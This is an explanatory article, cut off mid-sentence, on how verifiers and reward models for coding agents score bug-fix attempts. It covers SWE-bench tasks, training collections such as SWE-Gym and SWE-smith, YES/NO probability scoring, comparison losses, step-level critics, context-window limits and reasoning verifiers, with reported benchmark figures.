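# How reward models and verifiers for coding agents judge solutions, and how training data affects their accuracy

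## What coding agents produce and why their work needs judging

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands in a software project, often without human intervention until it finishes. An agent can attempt the same task many times, and because language models generate text with some randomness, the attempts differ, and some are right while others are wrong. A verifier, also called a reward model, is a model or procedure that scores an attempt for correctness. Most research on verifiers for coding agents concerns fixing bugs in existing open-source projects, largely because researchers can check afterwards which of these fixes were right.

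### From bug report to verdict

Projects on GitHub, the largest public host for code, keep a list of issues, which are bug reports and feature requests. A developer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers may merge. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses an issue from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-posed task. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into an algebraic expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report was a few lines long and included the code that caused the crash, along with an error message showing that the program had tried to read a variable named `kern` before giving it a value.

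An agent working on this task receives the text of the issue and the project's code repository as it stood before the fix. In a typical attempt, it might search for the definition of `kernS`, run the user's code to reproduce the crash, work out which path through the function leaves `kern` without a value, edit the function and run the code again. It then submits its solution as a patch, which is a set of code changes. The full record of the attempt, including the agent's thoughts, actions and tool outputs, is called the trajectory.

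Trajectories are usually much longer than patches. In SWE-bench, the benchmark that the SymPy task comes from, the developers' fixes average about 33 changed lines. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected successful trajectories for training, which averaged roughly 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

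The model works on the repository through a scaffold, such as the open-source OpenHands, which gives it tools and instructions. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect results. OpenAI cites GPT-4 scores on an easier subset of SWE-bench that range from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. When the model inside the scaffold is being judged or trained, it is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

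The patch is judged by tests that the agent never sees. When SymPy's developers repaired `kernS`, they added a line asserting that the function returns the expression 2x/(x−1) when given `(2*x)/(x-1)`. This is a fail-to-pass test, meaning that it fails on the old code and passes once the code is right. A patch that only suppressed the error and returned some other expression would fail it too. The patch must also pass regression tests, which pass both before and after the developers' fix, so a failure shows that the patch has broken something else. An attempt resolves the issue only if all the tests in both groups pass, and an agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

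In most research on verifiers, "correct" means that a solution passes the tests, which is a narrower standard than "good". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025.

### The benchmark, and how far agents have come

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the tests and kept only those that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of these tasks, with three developers reviewing each one, and discarded a task if any reviewer saw a serious fault in the issue text or the tests. It drew the 500 tasks of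 SWE-bench Verified from the remainder, and most verifier studies report their results on those 500.

Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, partly because models had been trained on some of the solutions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

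Agents still have room to improve. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades work by whether it is fit to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. But agents now complete much larger tasks than those in SWE-bench. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

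Most of the experiments on verifiers used much weaker agents than these, so their resolve rates are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The experiments are still useful evidence of how much a verifier improves a given agent's results, and which choices in the verifier's training increase that improvement.

### Four collections of training tasks

A verifier learns from attempts whose outcome is known, which should come from tasks outside the benchmark. Four collections of such tasks recur in the experiments, and Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on attempts from all four in *SWE-RM*. The main obstacle to building such a collection is the laborious work of installing each project with the right versions of everything it depends on, often years old, so that its tests can run.

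Pan and colleagues modeled SWE-Gym closely on SWE-bench, using real issues and the tests that developers wrote for them, and spent about 200 hours of human work on the installations. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used the same kinds of data in *SWE-rebench* but automated installation by having a language model read each project's documentation and write the installation recipe. The recipes worked for at least one task in 31% of repositories.

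The other two collections do not use human-written issues. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from commits, the individual changes recorded in a project's history. A language model writes an issue for each commit using the tests that the change repaired, and the pipeline generates tests for commits that came without them. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead damages working code. A language model rewrites functions badly or undoes old pull requests, or a program makes mechanical changes such as deleting a conditional. *SWE-smith* keeps a change only if it breaks a test that used to pass, and a language model writes the issue.

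| Collection | Built by | Tasks | Repositories | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Pan and colleagues | 2,438 | 11 | Human-written | Human-written |
| SWE-rebench | Badertdinov and colleagues | 21,336 | 3,468 | Human-written | Human-written |
| R2E-Gym | Jain and colleagues | 8,135, of which 4,578 avoid SWE-bench's repositories | 10 in the smaller set | Model-written | Existing where available, otherwise generated |
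| SWE-smith | Yang and colleagues | 50,137 | 128 | Model-written | The project's existing tests |

Agents seem to learn about as well from synthetic issue text as from real issue text. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 trajectories from real issues and another on 400 from synthetic issues, and the two resolved 28.0% and 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, respectively. This result does not show that the source of tasks matters as little for verifiers.

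### Why hidden tests are missing in ordinary use

The hidden test for `kernS` exists because somebody had already fixed `kernS`. Benchmarks are built from solved problems, but a developer who gives an agent an open issue has no finished fix to take a test from. The project's existing tests can show whether a patch broke something that used to work. But if they did not catch the original bug, they usually do not cover it, and would pass whether or not the agent fixed it.

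Usable tests are scarce even in retrospect. Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories. SWE-Gym contains less than 4% of these, the ones for which they built working installations and confirmed that the tests respond to the fix. Shum and colleagues cite scarcity as one reason to use verifiers that do not run tests. They argue that judging solutions accurately by tests requires comprehensive coverage, which is often unavailable, and that this limits the data on which an agent can train.

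### Three uses for a verifier

One use of judging solutions is to filter data for fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it becomes more likely to produce similar work. For coding agents, researchers usually have a strong model attempt many tasks, discard the failures, and train a weaker model on the successes. Pan and colleagues used 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to raise a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Yang and colleagues used the same method on a larger scale, with 17,906 attempts, of which about 36% succeeded. They kept at most three trajectories per task because too many easy successes made the trained model worse. Training on the remaining 5,016 trajectories, they reached 40.2%.

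Tests did the filtering in both cases. Where no tests exist, a verifier's score could replace them, but a good training example needs more than correctness. When Pan and colleagues added 868 successful attempts by their own fine-tuned model to the training set, the resolve rate on the easier SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

Reinforcement learning is more demanding. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task, and each attempt receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the behaviour behind high rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model. Failures count as well as successes, because a low reward makes the behaviour behind it less likely. People could not grade so many attempts by hand, which is why Badertdinov and colleagues insist on tasks that can be verified automatically. Tests normally supply the reward as a pass or fail, but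 a verifier can supply a graded score instead, or add one to the test result.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding, and reports a further gain of 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. The results of such training depend heavily on the reward, because a verifier that gave high scores to bad patches would train the model to write more of them.

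Selection is the use researchers have studied most. The agent makes *k* attempts at a task, the verifier scores each one, and the highest-scoring attempt becomes the submission. Best@*k* is the share of tasks on which the verifier's choice is correct. No selector can raise it above Pass@*k*, the share on which at least one of the *k* attempts is correct.

Pan and colleagues measured both on SWE-bench Verified, with their fine-tuned Qwen model as the agent and a second copy of the same base model, trained to estimate each trajectory's probability of success, as the verifier:

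| Attempts per task | Pass@*k* | Best@*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 29.8% |
| 16 | 42.8% | 32.0% |

With 16 attempts, the agent found a correct patch for more than twice as many tasks as it resolved with one. Choosing among the 16 at random would have lost nearly all of this gain, since a random pick does about as well as a single attempt. The verifier recovered 11.4 of the 22.2 available percentage points, or roughly half. For about 54 of the 500 tasks, it chose a wrong patch even though a correct one was among the candidates.

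The shortfall also grew from 8.0 points with eight attempts to 10.8 with sixteen. More attempts produce correct patches for harder tasks, but there are likely to be many failed patches for the same task, and the verifier has to rank the correct one above all of them.

Selection has less room to improve the results of stronger agents, but it still helps. On the same benchmark, selecting with the verifier of Shum and colleagues raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the more capable Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

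## How a trained verifier turns an agent's work into a score

Pan and colleagues' verifier picked one attempt out of 16 by giving each a score between 0 and 1. Most trained verifiers for coding agents compute this score the same way. A language model receives the record of an attempt and a question about whether it succeeded, and the score is the probability that the model answers YES rather than NO. Pan and colleagues set out this design for SWE-Gym. Jain and colleagues and Shum and colleagues reused it with small changes.

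### From transcript to probability

In SWE-Gym, the verifier's prompt opens with instructions to act as an expert judge of an AI assistant's work. The judge should consider whether the assistant completed the main task and handled edge cases, whether the final solution contains errors, and whether the assistant checked that it works. The trajectory follows as one long text, starting with the issue and then alternating between the agent's actions and tool output. The prompt ends with a request for a YES or NO answer.

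Jain et al. and Shum et al. also give the model the finished patch separately. Without it, the model would have to work out the final code from a series of edits, some of which the agent may have later undone.

Each training example is a prompt of this kind followed by the correct answer, which comes from running the fail-to-pass tests. Pan and colleagues used 1,318 successful attempts and 1,318 failed ones. Training works as it normally does for language models. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. Shum and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer, so the model learns to judge the agent's work but not to reproduce it.

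In use, the prompt stops where the answer would begin. The software then looks up the log probabilities of the two possible answers, l_yes and l_no, and computes the score:

`score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))`

Suppose the log probabilities are −0.4 for YES and −1.6 for NO. Taking exponentials gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.20. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.13, which belongs to other tokens, so the score is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.20), or about 0.77.

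A probability is much more useful than a bare answer for choosing among attempts. If the verifier answered YES for five of 16 attempts, those answers couldn't be used to rank the five, but their probabilities will almost always differ. The verifier is also fast because it generates only one token, though this means it can't write out its reasoning before judging, as some other verifiers do.

### Why the score is a logistic classifier

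A logistic classifier is one of the simplest tools in statistics for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The YES/NO score has the same form. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(l_yes) gives:

`score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(l_yes − l_no))) = σ(l_yes − l_no)`

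In the example the difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is again 0.77.

The difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" is a weighted sum. By the end of the prompt, a language model has condensed the text into a list of several thousand numbers, h. Its last layer holds a list of weights, w, for each token, and multiplying h by these weights and adding up the products gives the token's raw value. A log probability is the raw value minus a normalising term that is the same for every token, so the term cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another. The difference is therefore (w_yes − w_no)·h, which is a logistic classifier's total with h as the features. Fitting an ordinary logistic classifier changes only the weights, while fine-tuning also changes the features.

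The loss is almost the same too. For a successful attempt, it splits into two parts:

`−log P(YES) = −log(score) − log(P(YES) + P(NO))`

The first part is the logistic classifier's loss. The second part penalises only the probability that the model gives to tokens other than the two answer words, so it falls almost to zero once the model has learned to answer with one of them.

This loss determines both the order of the scores and their absolute level. On average, it is lowest when each score equals the success rate among attempts that look alike to the model, so about 77% of attempts that score 0.77 should succeed. This holds only when the mix of attempts is like the one in training. Half of Pan and colleagues' training examples were successes, but their agent resolved only about a fifth of SWE-bench Verified. A verifier trained on an even mix will tend to give scores that are too high where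 successes are rarer.

Some verifiers don't use the two words. For example, the OpenHands team trained a later critic (another name for a verifier) as an ordinary classifier with 26 outputs, one for success and 25 for features of the agent's behaviour.

### Training all of the weights or a small correction

Pan and colleagues tried two ways of fine-tuning the verifier. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, a rank-64 correction has 640,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

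LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning and produced the better verifier. When each verifier chose from eight attempts per task, the LoRA verifier's selections resolved 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the fully fine-tuned verifier's resolved 27.2%, a difference of 13 tasks. Pan and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that LoRA acts as regularisation, limiting how much the model can change and so making it less able to memorise its training examples.

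The training settings suggest the comparison was not quite even. The LoRA verifier trained for at most two passes through the data and the fully fine-tuned one for up to five, both at a learning rate of 0.0001, which is common for LoRA but high for full fine-tuning. Shum and colleagues later started from a fourteenth of that rate and made a single pass. The result is therefore weak evidence for LoRA in general, but better evidence that a large verifier is easy to overtrain on only 2,636 examples.

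### Learning from comparisons

A verifier can also learn from pairs of attempts in which one is better than the other. A scalar head replaces the model's usual last layer and outputs a single number, r, for each attempt, which can be positive or negative. The 1952 Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that attempt A is better than attempt B as σ(r_A − r_B).

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this to programming-contest problems, where the answer is a whole program rather than a repair to a repository. The basic training pair was two solutions to the same problem, one that passed every test and another that failed at least one test. The loss is −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the better solution's score and r₋ is the worse one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes this kind of training as logistic regression on differences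 in reward.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the verifier learns from comparisons how to rank solutions, but not what absolute level their scores should have. Scores of 5 and 3 imply that the first solution is better with probability 0.88, and so do scores of −1 and −3. Adding ten to every score on one problem and nothing on the next would leave the loss unchanged. The scores can therefore be used to pick the best of several attempts at one problem, but not to decide whether that attempt is good enough to accept.

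The lack of a fixed level in the scores also causes trouble in reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues wanted code that does not parse to receive the lowest reward, but the raw scores have no minimum. They gave such code zero and passed each valid program's raw score r through ln(1 + exp(r)), which is always positive and preserves the order of the scores. For example, −3 becomes 0.05 and 2 becomes 2.13. How far valid programs score above zero is still arbitrary.

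Only the relative values of the scores matter, too, when researchers fit Bradley–Terry scores directly to comparisons between a coding agent's attempts, without training a verifier on them. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits scores this way and therefore re-centres them after each round of fitting.

### Fixing both the order and the level

In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined comparisons with regression, which trains the verifier to match a target number. For each training task in SWE-Gym, they had their agent model write four patches and ran the tests on each. They set each patch's target by adding credit for applying cleanly to the code and for the share of tests passed, and subtracting a penalty for large edits. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a scalar head on the sum of two losses. One is the squared difference between score and target,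 and the other is a Bradley–Terry loss that gives more weight to pairs whose targets are further apart.

The regression term keeps the overall level of the scores near their targets, because adding ten to every score would now greatly increase the loss. It is less reliable at ranking patches. Suppose two patches have targets of 0.9 and 0.8, and the verifier scores them 0.84 and 0.86. Both errors are small, but the worse patch ranks higher, which the comparison term penalises.

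Li and colleagues tested the objectives by using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and measuring how well the trained model repaired bugs. It resolved 39.2% of SWE-bench Verified with regression alone, 38.8% with comparisons alone and 40.7% with both. The full system's results varied by about half a point across three training runs. Combining the two therefore probably helps, but the difference between regression and comparisons is too small to mean much.

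Their verifier is also unusual in that it receives only the patch. Without the issue or the surrounding code, it cannot check whether the patch fixes the reported bug. Yet adding the issue text lowered the final result from 40.7% to 39.4%, and giving the verifier the full context lowered it to 38.9%.

Li and colleagues suspect that a verifier that sees the issue learns to give high scores to patches for easy issues, whatever their quality. If so, the finding may not apply to choosing among attempts at the same task, because a bonus for easy issues would raise all their scores equally and leave their order unchanged. The bonus would still distort the scores when they are used as rewards. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, included solutions to other problems among their negative examples. This teaches a verifier to check that the code fits the problem, which it could not learn to do if it saw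 only the patch.

*BoostAPR* uses a second model to divide the credit for a patch among its edits. It splits the patch into runs of consecutive changed lines, scores each run, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. With the paper's settings, two runs with scores of 1 and 0 would receive shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If the whole patch scored 0.8, the first run would receive a reward of about 0.70 and the second about 0.10.

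To train this model, Li and colleagues counted every run in a passing patch as good. For failing patches, they used the error trace, which lists the function calls that led to the failure, and counted the edits on that path as bad. These labels are rough, because only 62% of those on failing patches came from a direct match with the trace and the rest came from cruder rules. Dividing the credit still raised the resolve rate from 38.3% to 40.7%. It also raised the rate on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, from 19.2% to 24.8%, although the training data was all Python.

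### Scoring unfinished work

The verifiers described so far judge an attempt after it ends. A step-level critic gives a score after each of the agent's actions to estimate how the attempt will turn out from there. Tests only provide a label for the end of an attempt, so researchers have to construct a training target for every earlier step.

*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a critic trained to predict a target for each action the OpenHands agent takes. If the final patch passes the tests, the last action's target is 1 and each earlier action's target is 0.99 times that of the action after it, so an action 50 steps before the end has a target of 0.61. If the patch fails, every target is 0. Using the critic to choose among five finished attempts raised the agent's result on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%.

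Under this rule, a wasted step in a successful attempt gets almost the same target as the step that found the bug. The critic can learn to tell them apart only by training on many attempts in which similar steps led to different outcomes. The discount also makes scores harder to interpret, because 0.6 could mean near-certain success in 50 steps or a 60% chance of success with the next action. The discount has no effect at the final action, so the scores of finished attempts remain comparable.

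Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, used a more refined target. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a scalar output, placed a marker at the end of each agent turn, and trained the number at that marker with a squared-error loss. The targets came from temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning in which a critic learns partly from its own later estimates. Leaving out the discount, the target for each step is:

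`target now = (1 − λ) × critic's estimate at next step + λ × target at next step`

The setting λ controls how much the final outcome counts toward each step's target. At λ = 1, the target is the actual result, and at λ = 0 it is the critic's estimate one step later. Suppose an attempt succeeded and the next step's target is 1, but the critic rates that step at only 0.4. With λ = 0.7, the current step's target is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.82. The target is below 1 to allow for the possibility that the agent got lucky later. A λ of 0.7 worked best, ahead of both 0 and 1.

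Zainullina and colleagues also found that the agent did better with less discounting, as the discount factor approached 1. A critic with heavier discounting favoured shorter attempts, in which the agent was more likely to miss steps such as reproducing the bug and testing the fix.

A step-level critic can guide an agent while it works. In one-step lookahead, the policy proposes several next actions, the critic scores each one before any is run, and the scaffold runs only the highest-scoring one. Exploring several steps ahead along each branch, as a chess program does, requires returning to earlier states. Coding agents usually work in Docker containers, which are isolated software environments, and Zainullina and colleagues argue that these can't be reliably saved and restored in the middle of an attempt.

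On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the fine-tuned Qwen agent resolved 22.8% without help and 32.4% with lookahead over four candidate actions. It resolved 37.6% when the critic chose among ten finished attempts, and 44.1% with both methods. The gains are large, but with only 50 tasks, these percentages are rough estimates for the whole benchmark. On all 500 tasks, a version with eight candidate actions and 15 attempts resolved 40.8%.

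Lookahead also exposes the critic's mistakes, because a scaffold that always takes the highest-scoring action will favour actions that the critic overrates. The average scores of failing attempts did rise under lookahead. Using more than eight candidates brought no further gain. Zainullina and colleagues expect that training the critic on the failures that lookahead produces would help.

Later work uses critics in different ways during an attempt. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses an evaluator guided by a rubric to discard weak actions early. *Qwen3 8B Critic SFT* gives short written guidance instead of a score. It learned to give this guidance from Claude Opus 4.6.

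### The context window as a hard limit

A verifier cannot score a trajectory longer than its context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a language model can process at once. Cutting the trajectory to fit is risky because the missing part might contain the decisive mistake or its correction. Li and colleagues likewise dropped training examples longer than 28,000 tokens instead of shortening them.

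Pan and colleagues' verifier and agent both had context windows of 32,000 tokens, so few of the agent's attempts would have been too long for the verifier. The limit matters more when the agent's window is longer than the verifier's. Later verifiers had longer windows. According to Shum and colleagues, the one in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) could take 76,000 tokens. Their own verifier, SWE-RM, takes 256,000.

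Shum and colleagues measured the effect of the window on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Context window (tokens) | Attempts the verifier could score | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

An attempt without a score cannot be selected, even if its patch is correct. With the smallest window, only about 80 of the 16,000 attempts had scores, so most tasks could not have had any. The agent appears to be Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolves 67.0% of tasks with a single attempt, so the verifier was adding nothing.

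The longest attempts had a disproportionately large effect. Raising the verifier's context limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens let it score another three quarters of all attempts and added 3.2 points. Raising it from 64,000 to 256,000 added 3.8 points, though it brought in only the last 11.7% of attempts. This makes sense if, as Shum and colleagues say, long attempts typically come from difficult tasks, where correct patches are rarer and losing one matters more.

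However, coverage probably does not explain the whole gain. The final doubling of the window made only about 80 more attempts scorable, yet the result rose by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Some of that rise may be due to chance or to other differences between the verifiers.

Shum and colleagues estimate that the model with a 256,000-token window needs about twice as much memory as one with a 32,000-token window, with little difference in response time. A verifier that sees only the patch, like the one in *BoostAPR*, largely avoids the need for a long window, since patches are much shorter than trajectories. Verifiers that need the whole trajectory will need longer windows as agents' own windows grow. Some agents can already take up to a million tokens, about four times as many as SWE-RM.

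## Verifiers that reason, explore the code or apply checklists before judging

A verifier that answers with a single token cannot work through the code in writing first, or look up code that the agent never opened. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example of a bug that is easy to miss without these steps. Two patches tried to fix how Django, a Python web framework, prints two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. One used `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. With Python's built-in `format`, both would give 76 for the year 476. But the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes. A model that assumed `format` was the built-in judged the patches equivalent, and found the crash only when it had to trace the definition.

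Before judging a solution, newer verifiers write an analysis, compare several attempts, search the repository, or draw up a checklist or a test.

### Training a verifier to explain its verdict

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a verifier that writes an analysis of the whole trajectory and then answers YES or NO. Their data came from CoderForge-Preview, an open collection of 258,000 trajectories on tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith. Qwen3-Coder-480B produced all of them in OpenHands. Hu and Chong dropped trajectories that exceeded 64,000 tokens or ended without a patch. For testing, they set aside all trajectories from a fifth of the issues.

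In the first of two training stages, Hu and Chong had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, compare one successful and one failed attempt at the same issue. Models tend to judge work better when they compare two attempts than when they see one alone. For each attempt, GPT-5.5 summarised the steps, classified any mistakes by type from a fixed list, and explained why the attempt succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong then edited each analysis to refer to only one attempt, because the finished verifier sees one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 10,390 of these analyses, each followed by the correct answer.

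The second stage was reinforcement learning on the other 91% of the training attempts, which had test results but no written analyses. The model wrote eight responses to each attempt. A response received +1 if its verdict agreed with the tests and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the eight responses. If six of the eight verdicts were right, the average would be 0.5, so the right ones would count as 0.5 above average and the wrong ones as 1.5 below. The reward depends only on the verdict, not the analysis, so a correct verdict reached for a bad reason still receives +1.

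On 43,445 test attempts, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. However, about 66% of these attempts pass their tests, so a verifier that always answered YES would also score 66%:

| Verifier | All tasks | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers YES | 66.2% | 67.8% | 65.5% | 66.1% |
| Original model | 56.6% | 59.8% | 56.2% | 56.0% |
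| After fine-tuning | 65.6% | 51.8% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 62.4% | 78.4% | 81.5% |

The original model almost always answered YES and recognised only 51 of the 14,704 failed attempts. It scored below 66% because many of its responses contained no usable verdict. The counts in Hu and Chong's results put this share at 14.5%, although they write in the text that 9.6% of responses were badly formatted. When the model gave a verdict, it was right 66.2% of the time, exactly as often as an automatic YES.

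Hu and Chong do not explain this bias. One likely cause is that failed attempts often look successful. An agent usually stops when it concludes that it has fixed the bug, and its closing messages reflect that conclusion.

Fine-tuning improved the verifier more than its overall accuracy suggests. The fine-tuned model recognised 62% of failures but rejected a third of successes, which offset the gain in overall accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a verifier recognises, shows the improvement better. It is 50% for a verifier that always answers YES, 65% for the fine-tuned model and 75% for the final model.

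On R2E-Gym, the final model's balanced accuracy is only 60%, and its plain accuracy is lower than it would be if it always answered YES. Hu and Chong suggest that this may be because there is less data from this collection. Its labels may also be less reliable, because some of its tests are machine-generated.

### Judging attempts side by side

SWE-Critix uses comparison only to create training data, whereas R4P, the verifier in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), compares patches when judging them. R4P receives an issue and four patches, without the trajectories, then reasons about the patches and lists those it considers correct. In reinforcement learning, its reward was the share of the four that it classified correctly. Random guesses would earn full reward only one time in 16, compared with half the time if it judged a single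 patch.

A verifier can also find a mistake in one patch by comparing it with others. If one patch fails when a value is missing and another supplies a default, the difference can help the verifier notice the missing case. Xu and colleagues found that models overrated patches when judging them one at a time.

R4P scored 72.2% on 1,340 patches from four agents. About half the patches were correct, so always answering YES would score about 50%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model R4P was built on, scored 55.9% when judging patches one at a time and 61.9% when judging four together. GPT-5 scored 76.2% without special training.

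Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, compare attempts without training a verifier at all. They show Gemini 2.5 Flash two trajectories and ask it to rate each on a 20-level scale. Most systems that use a language model as a judge keep only the most probable rating. Kwok and colleagues instead average all 20 ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one:

`score = Σ probability(rating) × rating`

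Suppose the model gives the first attempt a 70% chance of an 18 and a 30% chance of a 14, and the second attempt a 55% chance of an 18 and a 45% chance of a 14. The two attempts tie if each gets its most probable rating, 18, but their average ratings are 16.8 and 16.2. The method extends the idea behind the YES/NO score from two possible answers to 20.

Judges that give whole-number ratings often produce ties. On one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, a five-level judge rated a correct and an incorrect attempt equally in 88 of 100 runs and preferred the correct one in the other 12. Breaking the ties at random would have made it right about 56 times. Weighted averages were higher for the correct attempt 69 times on the same five-level scale and 77 times on the 20-level scale.

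Kwok and colleagues also repeat each comparison eight times for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. They average the results, convert the difference between two attempts into a probability of winning, and choose the attempt with the best average across its comparisons. When there are many attempts, they save work by comparing most of them only with the leaders from a short first round.

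On SWE-bench Verified, they chose among three attempts per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen attempts resolved 78.2% of the 500 tasks. Always submitting the Opus attempt would have resolved 76.8%, or seven fewer tasks. A perfect selector would have resolved 84.4%.

### Exploring the repository without running the patch

Giving a verifier access to the repository does not guarantee better judgements. Ugare and Chandra had models predict whether an agent's patch would get the same test results as the developers' own fix (the reference patch). They used 200 patches, half of them correct. The models could read the tests but not run them.

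Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87.5% of the time when its prompt included the full text of the edited files, and 87.0% of the time when it could explore the whole repository. Its accuracy rose to 93.0% when the prompt also required it to fill in a template by stating what each patch changes, tracing each test through the code and then drawing a conclusion. The template nearly doubled the average number of steps, from 20 to 38. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.5% with exploration alone, and to 91.5% with the template.

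These figures would probably be lower for an open issue, which has neither a reference patch nor tests for the fix. Even with the template, Opus sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from their names, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it.

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to explore the code in a structured way. It first reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it might break. A separate agent investigates each question using search and read commands and returns an answer with supporting code. The verifier then reads the answers and the patch under review and outputs 1 or 0. The probabilities of these two tokens determine the final score, as they do for the YES/NO score.

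Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to do all three parts of the job. To create the training data, they had a stronger model, GLM-5, carry out this whole procedure on patches with known test results. They kept only the runs that reached the right verdict, and allowed at most four patches that failed the tests for each one that passed. The data covered about 3,700 issues from SWE-Gym and Multi-SWE-RL, which includes several programming languages.

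Dockerless was tested on 776 attempts, half of them correct. The metric was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. On the 500 attempts from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless scored 81.0%, 14.3 points above the best earlier trained verifier, from DeepSWE. On the other 276, from a benchmark in several languages, it led by 9.2 points.

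Exploration explains little of this gain. Dockerless scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified without asking any questions, so the evidence from the repository added at most 2.7 points. Asking six or eight questions gave slightly worse results than asking four. The reference patch is probably a larger advantage, since DeepSWE's verifier and the other trained verifiers in the comparison were designed to work without one. GPT-5.4, which was given the reference patch but not trained for the task, scored 75.9%. Dockerless also started from a newer model than most of the other trained verifiers. Its training on exploration may have improved its judgement even when it asked no questions, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this separately.

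Dockerless needs a reference patch, so it cannot choose among attempts at an open issue. It is useful for training agents on past issues that have a fix but no working installation in which to run the tests.

Zeng and colleagues tried it for this purpose, with another copy of Qwen3.5-9B as the agent. They collected 16,000 attempts without installing each project's dependencies and fine-tuned the agent on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using different sources of reward:

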